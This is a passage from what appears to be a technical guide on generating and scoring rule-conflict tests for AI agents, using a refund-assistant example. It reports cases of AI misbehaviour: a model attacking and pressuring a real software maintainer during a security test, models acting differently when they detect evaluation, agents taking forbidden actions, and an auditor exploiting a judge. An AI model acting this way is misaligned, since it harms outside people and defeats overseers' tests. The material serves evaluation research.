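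- It makes the whole task nearly impossible. For example, "respond with exactly one word" would defeat most of the instructions in a prompt that asks for a detailed report.

If an instruction fails, the pipeline gives the model the reason and one chance to write a replacement. If the replacement also fails, the pipeline drops the instruction.

These checks can miss errors. For example, one published prompt gives a therapist agent three instructions that supposedly exclude each other: share experiences of breakups; when sharing experiences, share only those about workplace conflicts and never mention breakups; and share no personal experiences at all. But an agent that shares no experiences and doesn't mention breakups obeys both the second and the third. The mistake doesn't affect the score, because the third instruction has the highest rank. A solver would have detected the mistake if the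 translator had kept the word "when" in the second instruction.

Some of the model-written scoring checks also mishandled conditional instructions. A person reviewed 100 checks and found 81 faithful to their instructions, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. The most common error concerned instructions such as "always deliver tool calls using XML tags". A reply with no tool calls complies, but the check often marked it as a violation.

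### What random pairs leave untested

Language models can write tests for vague principles that no solver can handle, and their text can be given directly to the agent being tested. But even 300,000 queries cover only a small part of what could go wrong. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, so 150,000 random draws reach less than 3% of them. A tester with a list of ten values could test all 45 pairs.

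Even then, a scenario written for a pair of rules may not expose their conflict, because the writer chooses the circumstances. A language model asked to set R1 against R2 might write about a member who wants $350 back on day 20 but leave out that the manager is unavailable. The assistant could then get approval and follow both rules. A covering array of strength 4 would always include the missing circumstance.

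Scenarios built from pairs also can't expose the conflict among R3, R4 and R5, which arises only when all three apply. Random sampling wouldn't be practical for larger sets of values, since 3,307 values form about six billion triples.

The choice of model to write the scenarios affects which conflicts appear. Zhang and colleagues took their list of values from conversations with Claude, so the list favours values that Claude tends to express. The models that wrote the scenarios also refused many requests on sensitive topics, which left too few queries about real biological and chemical risks, where an agent's safety rules matter most. Using several models varies the style and topics, but it doesn't fill this gap if all of them refuse.

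### Joining a solver or covering array to a language-model writer

A program could choose the circumstances and leave only the wording to the language model. Several 2026 projects do part of this.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plans each scenario around five rules derived from documents such as contracts and government reports. A language model first decides which rule applies at each step and how the steps depend on one another. For each rule, it then writes a fragment containing the facts needed to trigger that rule, and it merges the fragments into one story. This method combines more than two rules, but nothing proves that they conflict, because the plan comes from a language model and the aim is to test reasoning.

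*RAISE* (2026), which concerns rules about who may access what, uses a program to plan its scenarios. The program selects actions and their conditions from a handwritten description of each domain. A condition may require, for example, that different people carry out two related steps. The program discards duplicates before any text is written. A tester can therefore count the combinations the scenarios contain, which is impossible when a language model invents the circumstances as it writes.

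A tester who uses a covering array should include constraints, such as the ban on flagged members, when building the table, because removing invalid rows afterward can leave some combinations untested. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) used an array of strength 4 to generate 357 kinds of request to a language model, then removed those that broke the documented format. Only 51 remained, and the paper no longer assumes that these cover every combination of four features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 13 of the 51.

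Other projects use a solver to check what a language model has written. Anand and colleagues did this for the scoring rules of their generated tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model writes five formal versions of a requirement. A solver finds values for which the versions differ, such as a temperature of exactly 40 °C, and the language model uses those values to write a clearer requirement. This improves the rules for a later search but doesn't produce scenarios.

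No published system appears to turn a conflict found by a solver, or a row of a covering array, into a conversation and then run it on an agent. Kleijwegt and colleagues' tool comes closest. It uses a language model to describe conflicts that a checker has found, but the descriptions are for the experts who repair the rules.

For the refund assistant, the solver would supply the facts: the customer is a member, the refund is $201, it is the day of delivery, and approval can't be obtained. A language model would write the customer's messages and the manager's absence notice. A second model, which hasn't seen the solver's facts, would then extract the facts from the finished text. If the first model had added that the manager would be back in five minutes, the extracted facts wouldn't match the solver's, and the tester would discard the scenario.

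## Keeping generated situations realistic

A scenario can reproduce the solver's facts exactly and still be useless to the shop, for example because no customer could be in that position. A realistic scenario must meet four separate requirements, and each refund situation in the table fails one of them.

| Demand | A situation that fails it |
|---|---|
| The facts are consistent | A flagged member asks for a refund, although the shop's software suspends the membership of every flagged account. |
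| A lawful history leads to the situation | A flagged customer quotes yesterday's message from the assistant about the flag. The assistant could only have sent it by breaking R5. |
| The situation is likely enough to matter | A member asks for $200.01 back in the last minute of day 60, on a night when every manager is ill. |
| The text looks like real use | A customer writes, "I am a member, my refund exceeds $200 and no manager is available." |

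The clash between R1 and R3 is a false alarm, even in a well-written conversation, because it requires inconsistent facts. A situation that no lawful sequence of events can produce is also a false alarm. An unlikely conflict is still real, but less urgent. Unnatural text doesn't remove a conflict either, but it may make the agent behave differently than it would with a real customer.

### Constraints that are too loose or too strict

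Solvers and covering-array programs have no information about the shop beyond what the tester gives them. Changing one world constraint can greatly change the conflicts they find:

| World constraints | Possible situations | Conflicts | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 34 | 16 of the conflicts involve flagged members, who don't exist |
| No flagged members | 48 | 18 | None |
| No flagged members, and a manager is always available | 24 | 8 | The clash between R1 and R2 disappears |

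The shop's owner can reject a spurious conflict in a minute by looking at its witness, but a hidden conflict produces no witness, and the solver's proof that there are no other conflicts can falsely reassure the tester. Starting with few constraints is therefore safer. The tester can add one when a witness is clearly impossible and someone can name the software, law or physical fact that prevents it. A general tendency, such as "managers are usually around", is not enough to justify a constraint.

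Ben Abdessalem and colleagues needed constraints on how their driving simulations begin. Engineers set the permitted range of each position and speed. The self-driving car also had to start behind the car ahead, at about the safe distance sd and at nearly the same speed:

> sd − ε ≤ x_ahead − x_car ≤ sd + ε and |v_car − v_ahead| ≤ ε′

Here ε and ε′ are small constants. Without this constraint, the search could start the car two metres behind a much slower one and report a collision that no priority rule could have prevented. But the constraint also excludes situations where another driver has just cut in at a lower speed, which happens on real roads and which both cruise control and emergency braking have to react to.

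Another constraint is meant to place the traffic sign far enough away for the car to react. This requires a minimum distance, but the formula in the paper, |x_sign − x_car| < c, sets a maximum, which may be a misprint. A program using this formula would allow a sign one metre ahead of the car, so world constraints need the same checking as translated rules.

### Searching for a whole history

Whether a constraint on a single moment holds depends on everything that could have happened before it. For example, the ban on flagged members fails if the sign-up page doesn't check for flags, because a flagged customer can then buy a new membership. In that case, R1 and R3 really do conflict.

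To check a constraint C, the tester describes each event that can change the shop's records, such as flagging an account or joining as a member. Let Step(s, s′) mean that a single event turns state s into state s′. C always holds if it holds at the start and no event can break it:

> Start(s) ⇒ C(s)
>
> C(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

With the faulty sign-up page, a solver would find a counterexample to the second condition, a flagged non-member who joins.

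The tester can also have the solver search for a complete history that ends in a conflict:

> Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Conflict(sₖ)

The agent must also have broken no rule earlier in the history. This excludes the customer who quotes the assistant's message about the flag. But if a human colleague could have mentioned the flag, the solver can return a history in which the customer already knows about it and R5 still forbids the assistant to confirm it. The scenario's writer can also use the history as a backstory, including details such as when the shop flagged the account and who told the customer.

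The search covers only histories of up to k events. Anand and colleagues set their limit at 16 tool calls because most of their tasks needed only a few and longer sequences slowed the solver considerably. A search with that limit would miss a situation that takes 17 events to reach.

### Starting from logged cases

A logged conversation actually happened, so its facts are consistent and some history led to them. The tester can look for the conflict that requires changing the fewest facts in a logged case. Suppose a member asked for a $350 refund on day 20, and a manager approved it after six minutes. Making the manager unreachable is enough to create a conflict between R1 and R2, and the customer's wording can stay the same. Other changes require further edits. If the tester flags a logged member's account, they must also remove the membership and any message in which the assistant thanked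 the customer for being a member.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used small changes to investigate a real incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute when it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone outside the test. The researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person. They combined only compatible edits.

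With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when asked that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The rest of the case stayed the same, so the added section must have caused the drop.

OpenAI uses logged cases on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Rates of misbehaviour in these replies correlated strongly with those after release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but individual predictions could be far off. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a browser as a calculator while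 behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. The log records what each tool returned to the old model, but a new model may make different calls. For coding agents, they had a language model simulate the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only network services. They then tested whether a second model could tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulator had these resources, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

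Testers without logs can use public collections of conversations. Predictions from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data.

### Weighting by frequency

The share of possible situations that contain a conflict doesn't show how often customers will encounter it. Suppose half of all refund requests come from members within 60 days, 4% of those are for more than $200, and no manager is reachable 10% of the time. If these circumstances are independent, R1 and R2 clash in

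> 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002

of all requests, or 20 in 10,000. They clash in 2 of the 48 possible situations, which is about 4%, so treating all situations as equally common would overstate the frequency roughly twentyfold.

But the circumstances may not be independent. Expensive returns may peak after the holidays, when managers are also away. It is better to count how often the whole combination occurs in the log than to multiply separate percentages.

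The tester can still run rare situations more often than they occur in use. To estimate how often the agent will fail in use, the tester multiplies the failure rate in each kind of situation by that situation's real frequency, then adds the results. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of correction for studying rare failures.

### Turning the solver's values into a conversation

The solver's witness for R1 and R2 is only a list of values: $201, day 0, a member, unflagged, no approval. To run it, the tester has to decide where the assistant will come across each fact. Anand and colleagues put facts that an agent can look up in a database and state the others in the prompt, for example that a request is still pending. For the refund assistant, the scenario could look like this:

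| Fact | Where the assistant finds it |
|---|---|
| Refund of $201 | Order record with two items, at $120.50 and $80.50 |
| Day of delivery | Delivery date in the order record, and the system clock |
| Unflagged member | Customer record |
| No approval obtainable | The approval tool returns "no manager on duty until 9:00 tomorrow" |

The customer only has to write something like "both of these arrived today and neither fits, can I get my money back?" A message that included the membership status and the exact total would sound like a test. The customer also shouldn't mention information that only the shop has, such as whether the account is flagged.

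The missing approval is the hardest fact to preserve, because the assistant may try the tool again, email a deputy or wait. If a language model simulates the tools and invents an approval on the second attempt, the conflict disappears during the test. So the simulator needs an instruction that nobody can approve the refund before the conversation ends. The tester should also check the finished transcript, not just the opening messages.

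The second model, which extracts the facts from the finished text, needs to see everything the assistant can see and should be able to report a fact as "not stated". The extracted values don't have to match the solver's exactly, because the tester can rerun the solver's query with them. If the writer changed the price to $215, the conflict remains and the tester can keep the situation. If the writer added that the customer had already received $50 back, only $151 remains and there is no longer a conflict. If the model reports "not stated" for the manager, the text leaves open whether the assistant could have complied.

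This model may share the writer's mistakes, as Shashank's two translators sometimes did. The tester can measure how reliable the model is by changing a fact in some scenarios and counting how many of the changes it catches.

### Ratings of realism

Reviewers can judge separately whether a situation could occur and whether the scenario portrays it well. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) does this for unexpected changes in an agent's computer environment. One score rates plausibility, from conditions that are implausible or exist only in the test up to documented or widely recognised failures. Another rates how faithfully the test reproduces the condition. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) similarly has people rate whether they or their colleagues would write a given message and whether they would ever encounter the situation.

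Some contradictions are obvious only to specialists. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), licensed clinicians rate the invented patients and give the lowest score to a clinically impossible combination of details. In the refund shop, the person who maintains the membership software would be the right reviewer for a flagged member.

Generated scenarios often have a believable setting but weaker tools and task design. In *SchemeArena* (2026), people rated 40 scenarios designed to tempt agents into deception. The average ratings were 3.83 for the plausibility of the environment and 3.88 for the agent's role, but 2.93 for whether the tools were appropriate and 2.70 for whether the task could be solved. Tool suitability and solvability matter most for rule conflicts, because a missing tool can create a conflict that wouldn't exist in real use.

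Frequent agreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily mean they checked the scenarios carefully. Two people reviewed 160 scenarios for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), judging the realism, the tools and the type of risk, and reached the same pass-or-fail decision on 147. If nearly all the scenarios passed, two careless reviewers would have agreed almost as often.

Language models can help rate realism. In *PQR* (2026), the average score from three models correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of how realistic generated customer questions were. That is good enough to discard the worst questions before a person reads the rest. Liu and colleagues also filtered ConflictScope's scenarios for realism.

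People can have trouble telling simulated users from real ones. In a blind study for *PersonaForge* (2026), participants judged 72% of the simulated users and 75% of the real users to be real people. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance, though the study had only 64 transcripts.

Language models can usually tell a complete test from a real conversation. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models an audit conducted with Petri next to a real conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic in 10% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1%.

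The researchers then had the auditing model draft several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from the model under test, which also picked the most realistic version. This raised the figures to 26% and 6%, but the audits drifted from what they were supposed to test. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism kept to the purpose of the audit only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8.

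The more realistic audits put less pressure on the model and gave it a person it could contact. In the refund example, giving the assistant a manager to contact would remove the clash between R1 and R2, so the tester should check the facts again after the last revision.

### Whether models recognise tests and act differently

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Scores also depended on which real conversations were used, because every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as less test-like.

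Conventional tests are especially easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it labelled at least 98.9% of them as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Conversations continued from real logs aroused suspicion at rates within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, which is another advantage of starting from a logged case.

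A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a tester can't rule out recognition by reading its replies. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six open-weight models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test.

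Evidence on whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

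By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in comparable real work at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

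If the rules truly conflict, an agent that recognises the test still can't obey them all, but it may break a different rule than it would in real use. An assistant that suspects a test of honesty might tell a flagged customer about the flag, which breaks R5. If the same assistant would give a real customer a vague excuse, which breaks R4, the test would lead the shop to prepare for the wrong failure.

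Improvements are also hard to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack people outside its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much safer the models had become.

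Models can also mistake real use for a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 decided the real maintainer was a planted character, partly because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many real projects have. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes the environment is simulated.

### Whether rare or odd situations are worth testing

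Polishing the text may not make an odd situation convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' suspicion depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Many rule conflicts are inherently unusual tasks, so a tester who keeps only scenarios that no model suspects may discard some of these conflicts.

Suspicion caused by the task itself damages a test less than suspicion caused by a clumsy simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the same tasks occur in real use, they will arouse similar suspicion there, so the test remains a reasonable guide to how the agent will behave.

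A situation that someone can create on purpose is also worth testing, even if it is rare in the log. R1 and R2 may clash in only 20 of 10,000 requests today, but if customers discover that the assistant pays large refunds without approval when no manager is on duty, some will start asking at those times. A fraudster could also open several accounts, request a refund on each, and compare the refusals to learn which accounts the shop has flagged.

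If the harm is large, even accidental cases matter. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would see it about once a day. They recommend other kinds of tests for such failures.

Reviewers' sense of what is far-fetched can also be wrong. During a security test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real person into accepting malicious code. Before July 2026, many reviewers would probably have rejected that scenario. *When Successful Strategies Fail* uses its realism scores to group results rather than to reject tests, so readers can examine the odd cases separately.

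Testing odd situations is worthwhile only up to a point, because there is no end of them and each takes time to write and run. Adding an exception for a rare case also makes the rulebook longer and may cause new conflicts. It makes sense to test common situations first, along with rare ones that could cause great harm or that someone would profit from creating.

Running an impossible situation is pointless, but the tester should still record what makes it impossible. For R1 and R3, the obstacle is the software that suspends flagged members. Whoever next changes that software needs to know that two of the assistant's rules depend on it.

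## Scoring the agent and interpreting a clean result

In a true rule conflict, every reply breaks at least one rule, so a check that demands full compliance would fail every agent. To compare agents, a tester needs a standard for which violations are acceptable and a reliable record of which ones occurred. If the tests find no problems, the tester also has to judge how much that proves.

### Standards for situations with no compliant answer

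There are at least four plausible standards. The table applies them to the two conflicts in the refund example.

| Standard | Member wants $350 back, no manager | Flagged customer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a stated priority | Wait, if R2 ranks above R1 | Refuse without naming the flag, if R3 and R5 rank above R4 |
| Do the least harm | Probably wait, since the shop can still pay tomorrow | Open to dispute |
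| Report the conflict | Pay or wait, and admit which rule that breaks | Refuse, and tell the shop about the conflict |
| Ask someone with authority | Ask whoever can waive R1 or R2 | Ask the shop what to tell the customer |

Scoring is easiest when the conflicting rules have a stated priority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests conflicts among operators, users and tool outputs, counts a reply as a success if it follows the higher-priority requirement. A refusal can satisfy a ban but not a rule that requires an action, and an empty reply always fails. The benchmark also includes requests without a conflict. In the refund shop, such requests would expose an assistant that never breaks R2 or R3 because it refuses everyone.

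Once rules are ranked, they no longer conflict. If the shop never ranked R1 and R2, a tester who scores the assistant against a ranking is deciding for the shop which rule takes priority.

The least-harm standard can contradict a stated priority. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave three open-weight models 52 scenarios in which a user's saved preferences contradict a developer's written procedure. In some, the user forbids an action that the procedure requires, such as migrating a database. Pandey considers it safer to hold back, because an agent can carry out a postponed action later but often can't undo a completed one. With no stated priority, GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28% of runs. After Pandey added an instruction that the procedure takes precedence, the rate rose to 90%. This increase counts as an improvement if the agent is scored on following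 the stated priority, but as a decline if it is scored on least harm.

Holding back isn't always safer, however. A care robot that delays calling the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds may do irreversible harm.

Reporting the conflict lets someone correct the choice and repair the rules. But the assistant can't explain the conflict to a flagged customer without revealing the flag, so its report has to go somewhere only the shop can read.

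The agent also needs a suitable way to ask. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) recommends giving agents an explicit action for abstaining or escalating, so that the next tool call doesn't overwrite a conflict they have raised. If the person it asks can resolve the matter in time, the situation was not a conflict. Otherwise, the tester still has to judge what the agent does while it waits.

A tester can also score several qualities separately. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) rates replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether the agent identifies the conflict and whether it asks about the fact that would settle it. The paper also labels the agent's commitment safe, partial or unsafe in 62 high-risk cases. For the refund assistant, the tester could record which rules each reply broke, whether the assistant reported the conflict, and whom it asked. The shop could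 then change its standard without rerunning the tests.

### Scoring by code, by solver or by a judge model

R2 and R3 concern payments, so ordinary code can check them using the payment tool's log. Code takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it detects only what its author anticipated. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), coded rules caught every planted fault of four types and none of two other types. An extra rule about the order of calls caught all 50 faults of one missed type, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that had passed the benchmark's own check.

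A solver can check rules about order without separate code for each one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present a system that does this in three steps:

1. It turns the agent's tool calls into a sequence of events, each with its action, named inputs, success or failure, and output.
2. A language model translates the written rules into a small formal language, using only names that occur in the record.
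3. For each rule, a solver checks whether the recorded facts contradict it. If they do, the unsatisfiable core identifies the event responsible.

R2 would become "every payment over $200 comes after a manager's approval for the same order". VIGIL treats the record as complete, so an approval missing from it counts as never given. The query is easy, unlike a search for conflicts, because the agent's actions are already fixed. VIGIL also checks each rule separately, so it can report which rules an agent broke in a conflict.

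Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read each whole run, and with two systems that check one action at a time. They used 152 runs, of which 72 broke a rule.

| Method | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Judge model | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, one action at a time | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, one action at a time | 34 | 12 |

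VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations and the judge found 66.7%. VIGIL's advantage seems to come from detecting violations of rules that link several actions, because the two performed almost equally well on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose violations are mostly visible in a single action.

Li and colleagues trace VIGIL's errors to two causes. It misses violations it can't observe, such as a script deleting a file without the required integrity check. Its false alarms come from mistranslated rules. In one case, the language model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, and VIGIL then flagged someone for moving a single appointment.

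R4 requires the agent to give the true reason for a refusal, and neither code nor a solver can read a reply and decide whether it does. A judge model can try, but its verdicts need checking. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from a public benchmark and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one twice. The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, so repeating the judgement would not have revealed that it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

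Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent changed a customer's record when the policy required it to refuse.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the correct final database | 11 |
| Coded check: was a change due, and did one occur? | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge, with or without the policy | 0 or 1 |
| Strongest judge, without the policy | 5 |
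| Strongest judge, with the policy | 11, but it also failed most correct conversations |

The coded check's perfect score is unsurprising, because a case counted as forbidden only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is what the check detects. The judges' misses are more informative. A polite ending may have hidden the mistake in many of the conversations they missed, as it did in the example Im describes. People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on it in 65% of conversations, and in 74% after clarifying the criteria.

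A policy's wording can also affect a judge's verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether four models' verdicts depended only on the policy's content and the agent's actions. The models' reliability scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.70.

A search that rewards violations can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *PROBE* (2026), one auditing model learned to provoke agents into breaking rules. During training, the judge reported more violations of the rule against making changes without confirmation, with the count rising from 133 to 302. A check written in code confirmed none of them.

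For the refund assistant, it makes sense to check payments with code or a solver and ask the judge narrow questions, such as "Does this reply reveal that the account is flagged?" People should check a sample of the judge's answers.

True conflicts also help check the scorer. Every reply to a flagged customer breaks R3, R4 or R5, so if the scorer finds no violation, either the scoring is wrong or the situation isn't the conflict the tester intended. Shashank saw a clean result like this with the product-launch prompt, which no email can satisfy if the greeting counts as part of the body. A judge model passed three emails on every checklist item and called the prompt satisfiable. It had not counted the greeting as part of the body, which is a defensible reading, but it didn't mention that counting the greeting makes the prompt impossible to satisfy.

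### How agents choose between conflicting instructions

Laddha and colleagues built WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios, to study which instruction an agent follows. Each scenario contains up to five mutually exclusive instructions. For example, instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note may each require a different style for the names in a data file. Code can identify which instruction the agent followed, so the benchmark doesn't need a judge model. They kept the wording fixed and changed how each instruction reached the model. They collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models, most of them run with reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations in all.

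Position had a large effect. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won in 72% to 95% of *decided* replies, meaning those that followed one of the instructions. When the lines were in separate messages, the first won in only 23% to 63%. The model families also differed:

| Model family | Later of two messages wins | Operator's instruction wins when sent first |
|---|---|---|
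| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

The middle column covers conflicts among the user, tool results and saved notes. When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the operator's instruction was sent first, the agent followed it over the conflicting instruction less often if it was in the system message than if it was in a labelled user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations, although an operator might expect the system message to give an instruction extra weight.

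If a refund assistant breaks R1 and keeps R2, the order of the rules in its prompt may be the reason. The tester should therefore swap the rules and repeat the test before concluding that the assistant prioritizes R2 over R1.

Results on pairs only partly predict what happens when more instructions conflict. Two models might each split evenly on every pair, yet when three instructions conflict, one might still split evenly while the other always follows the first. Laddha and colleagues used the pairs to forecast conflicts among three and five instructions. Knowing whether each instruction came before or after the task improved the forecasts in every configuration, but these forecasts still closed only 6% to 76% of the gap between an even guess and the observed frequencies. R3, R4 and R5 have no pairwise conflicts to forecast from, so the tester has to test the three-rule conflict directly.

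Agents also don't reliably follow a stated priority. When each instruction carried a priority number, the best configuration followed the higher-priority one in 98.5% of replies that followed one of the two. The rate fell to 87.1% when the count included complete replies that followed neither. A tester has to decide beforehand how to count such replies.

### Why some agents mention conflicts and others don't

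At most 2.92% of decided replies to pairs in WhoWins flagged the conflict or hedged. By contrast, in the Formal Context Protocol's code tasks, the models' summaries named the conflict in 25 of 30 cases. The two settings differ in several ways:

- **Room to explain.** The code writers ended with a summary for the person who had made the request. Many WhoWins replies consist of a tool call or a data file, where an explanation would be out of place.
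- **Models.** Shashank used three recent Claude models. WhoWins covers open-weight models, some of them very small.
- **What counts.** The WhoWins figure leaves out replies that stop to ask a question, since these follow neither instruction. It also relies on keyword patterns, which can miss unusual phrasing.
- **Source of the conflict.** Each coding request contained a contradiction in what one person wanted. In WhoWins, the instructions usually come from different sources, and a model may treat a later one as a correction.

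Neither experiment varied these differences separately, so they don't show which matters most. Pandey's results suggest that it matters whether a model has room to explain itself. When models resolved a conflict through a tool call, 98.8% of the replies contained no text. Across all 1,383 runs, models named the conflict in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. A separate field for reporting conflicts might raise these figures, but Pandey didn't test one.

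No program could satisfy the conflicting rules, so naming a conflict didn't lead the code writers to a compliant one. The three models each resolved the conflict differently in the checkout task, but they all made the same choice in each of the other nine tasks. For example, all three stopped retrying a payment after three attempts, although another rule said to keep trying. As Xie and colleagues warned, comparing the models' replies would not reveal a conflict that they all resolve the same way.

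The models also wrote their own tests, up to 745 for one program, and every program passed the tests its own model had written. An agent's own checks tend to encode the choice it has already made, so passing them is poor evidence that it obeyed every rule.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the shop resolves the flagged-account conflict by changing R4 so that the assistant may say it can't discuss the reason. The tester reruns the six pairwise tests, and the assistant now obeys every rule in all of them. A single compliant reply proves that a situation is not a conflict, unless the assistant complied only by guessing correctly about something it couldn't know. The six tests include every possible pair of values, so no pair of circumstances is enough on its own to cause a conflict.

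R1 and R2 still conflict, however, when four circumstances coincide. "No conflict of strength 2 remains" is true of the new rulebook, but "no conflict remains" is false. Even the narrower statement depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| The factors and values are complete | No factor records whether the assistant has already promised a refund |
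| The world constraints are true | The sign-up page lets flagged customers become members |
| The translation is correct | The scoring rule for R1 allows the assistant to wait for approval |
| The text contains the intended facts | The customer's message leaves out that the item arrived last week |
| The scoring is reliable | The judge accepts a false reason for a refusal |

One clean run per situation is enough to support a claim about the rules, but not one about the assistant, which might ask for approval today and pay $350 without asking tomorrow. Concluding that the assistant obeys the rules in these situations also requires assuming that there were enough runs.

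### How many runs are enough

If the assistant fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 1 − (1 − p)^n to be at least 95%, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). With p = 0.1, this minimum is 28.4, so the tester needs 29 runs.

| Chance of failure per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
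|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in 29 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. After ten clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 26% at that confidence level.

Detecting that an agent has become worse takes more runs than seeing it fail once. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide. If the shop requires a failure rate below 5%, 29 clean runs are inconclusive and 59 are enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as there was enough evidence reduced the number of runs by 78%.

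The runs also need to use different messages. Suppose one in ten customer messages always leads the assistant to pay without approval, and the other nine never do. Repeating one message 29 times has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while 29 different messages have a 95% chance. Laddha and colleagues similarly recommend testing each conflict with several scenarios as well as several replies. If the shop changes the assistant's model or prompt, the earlier runs tested only the old version.

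### Proofs about rules and samples of behaviour

A solver can prove that the formal rules have no conflict without running the assistant. But this shows only that a compliant answer always exists, and the assistant may still give one that breaks the rules.

Sampling the assistant shows what it did, including mistakes nobody had anticipated, but only in the conversations that took place.

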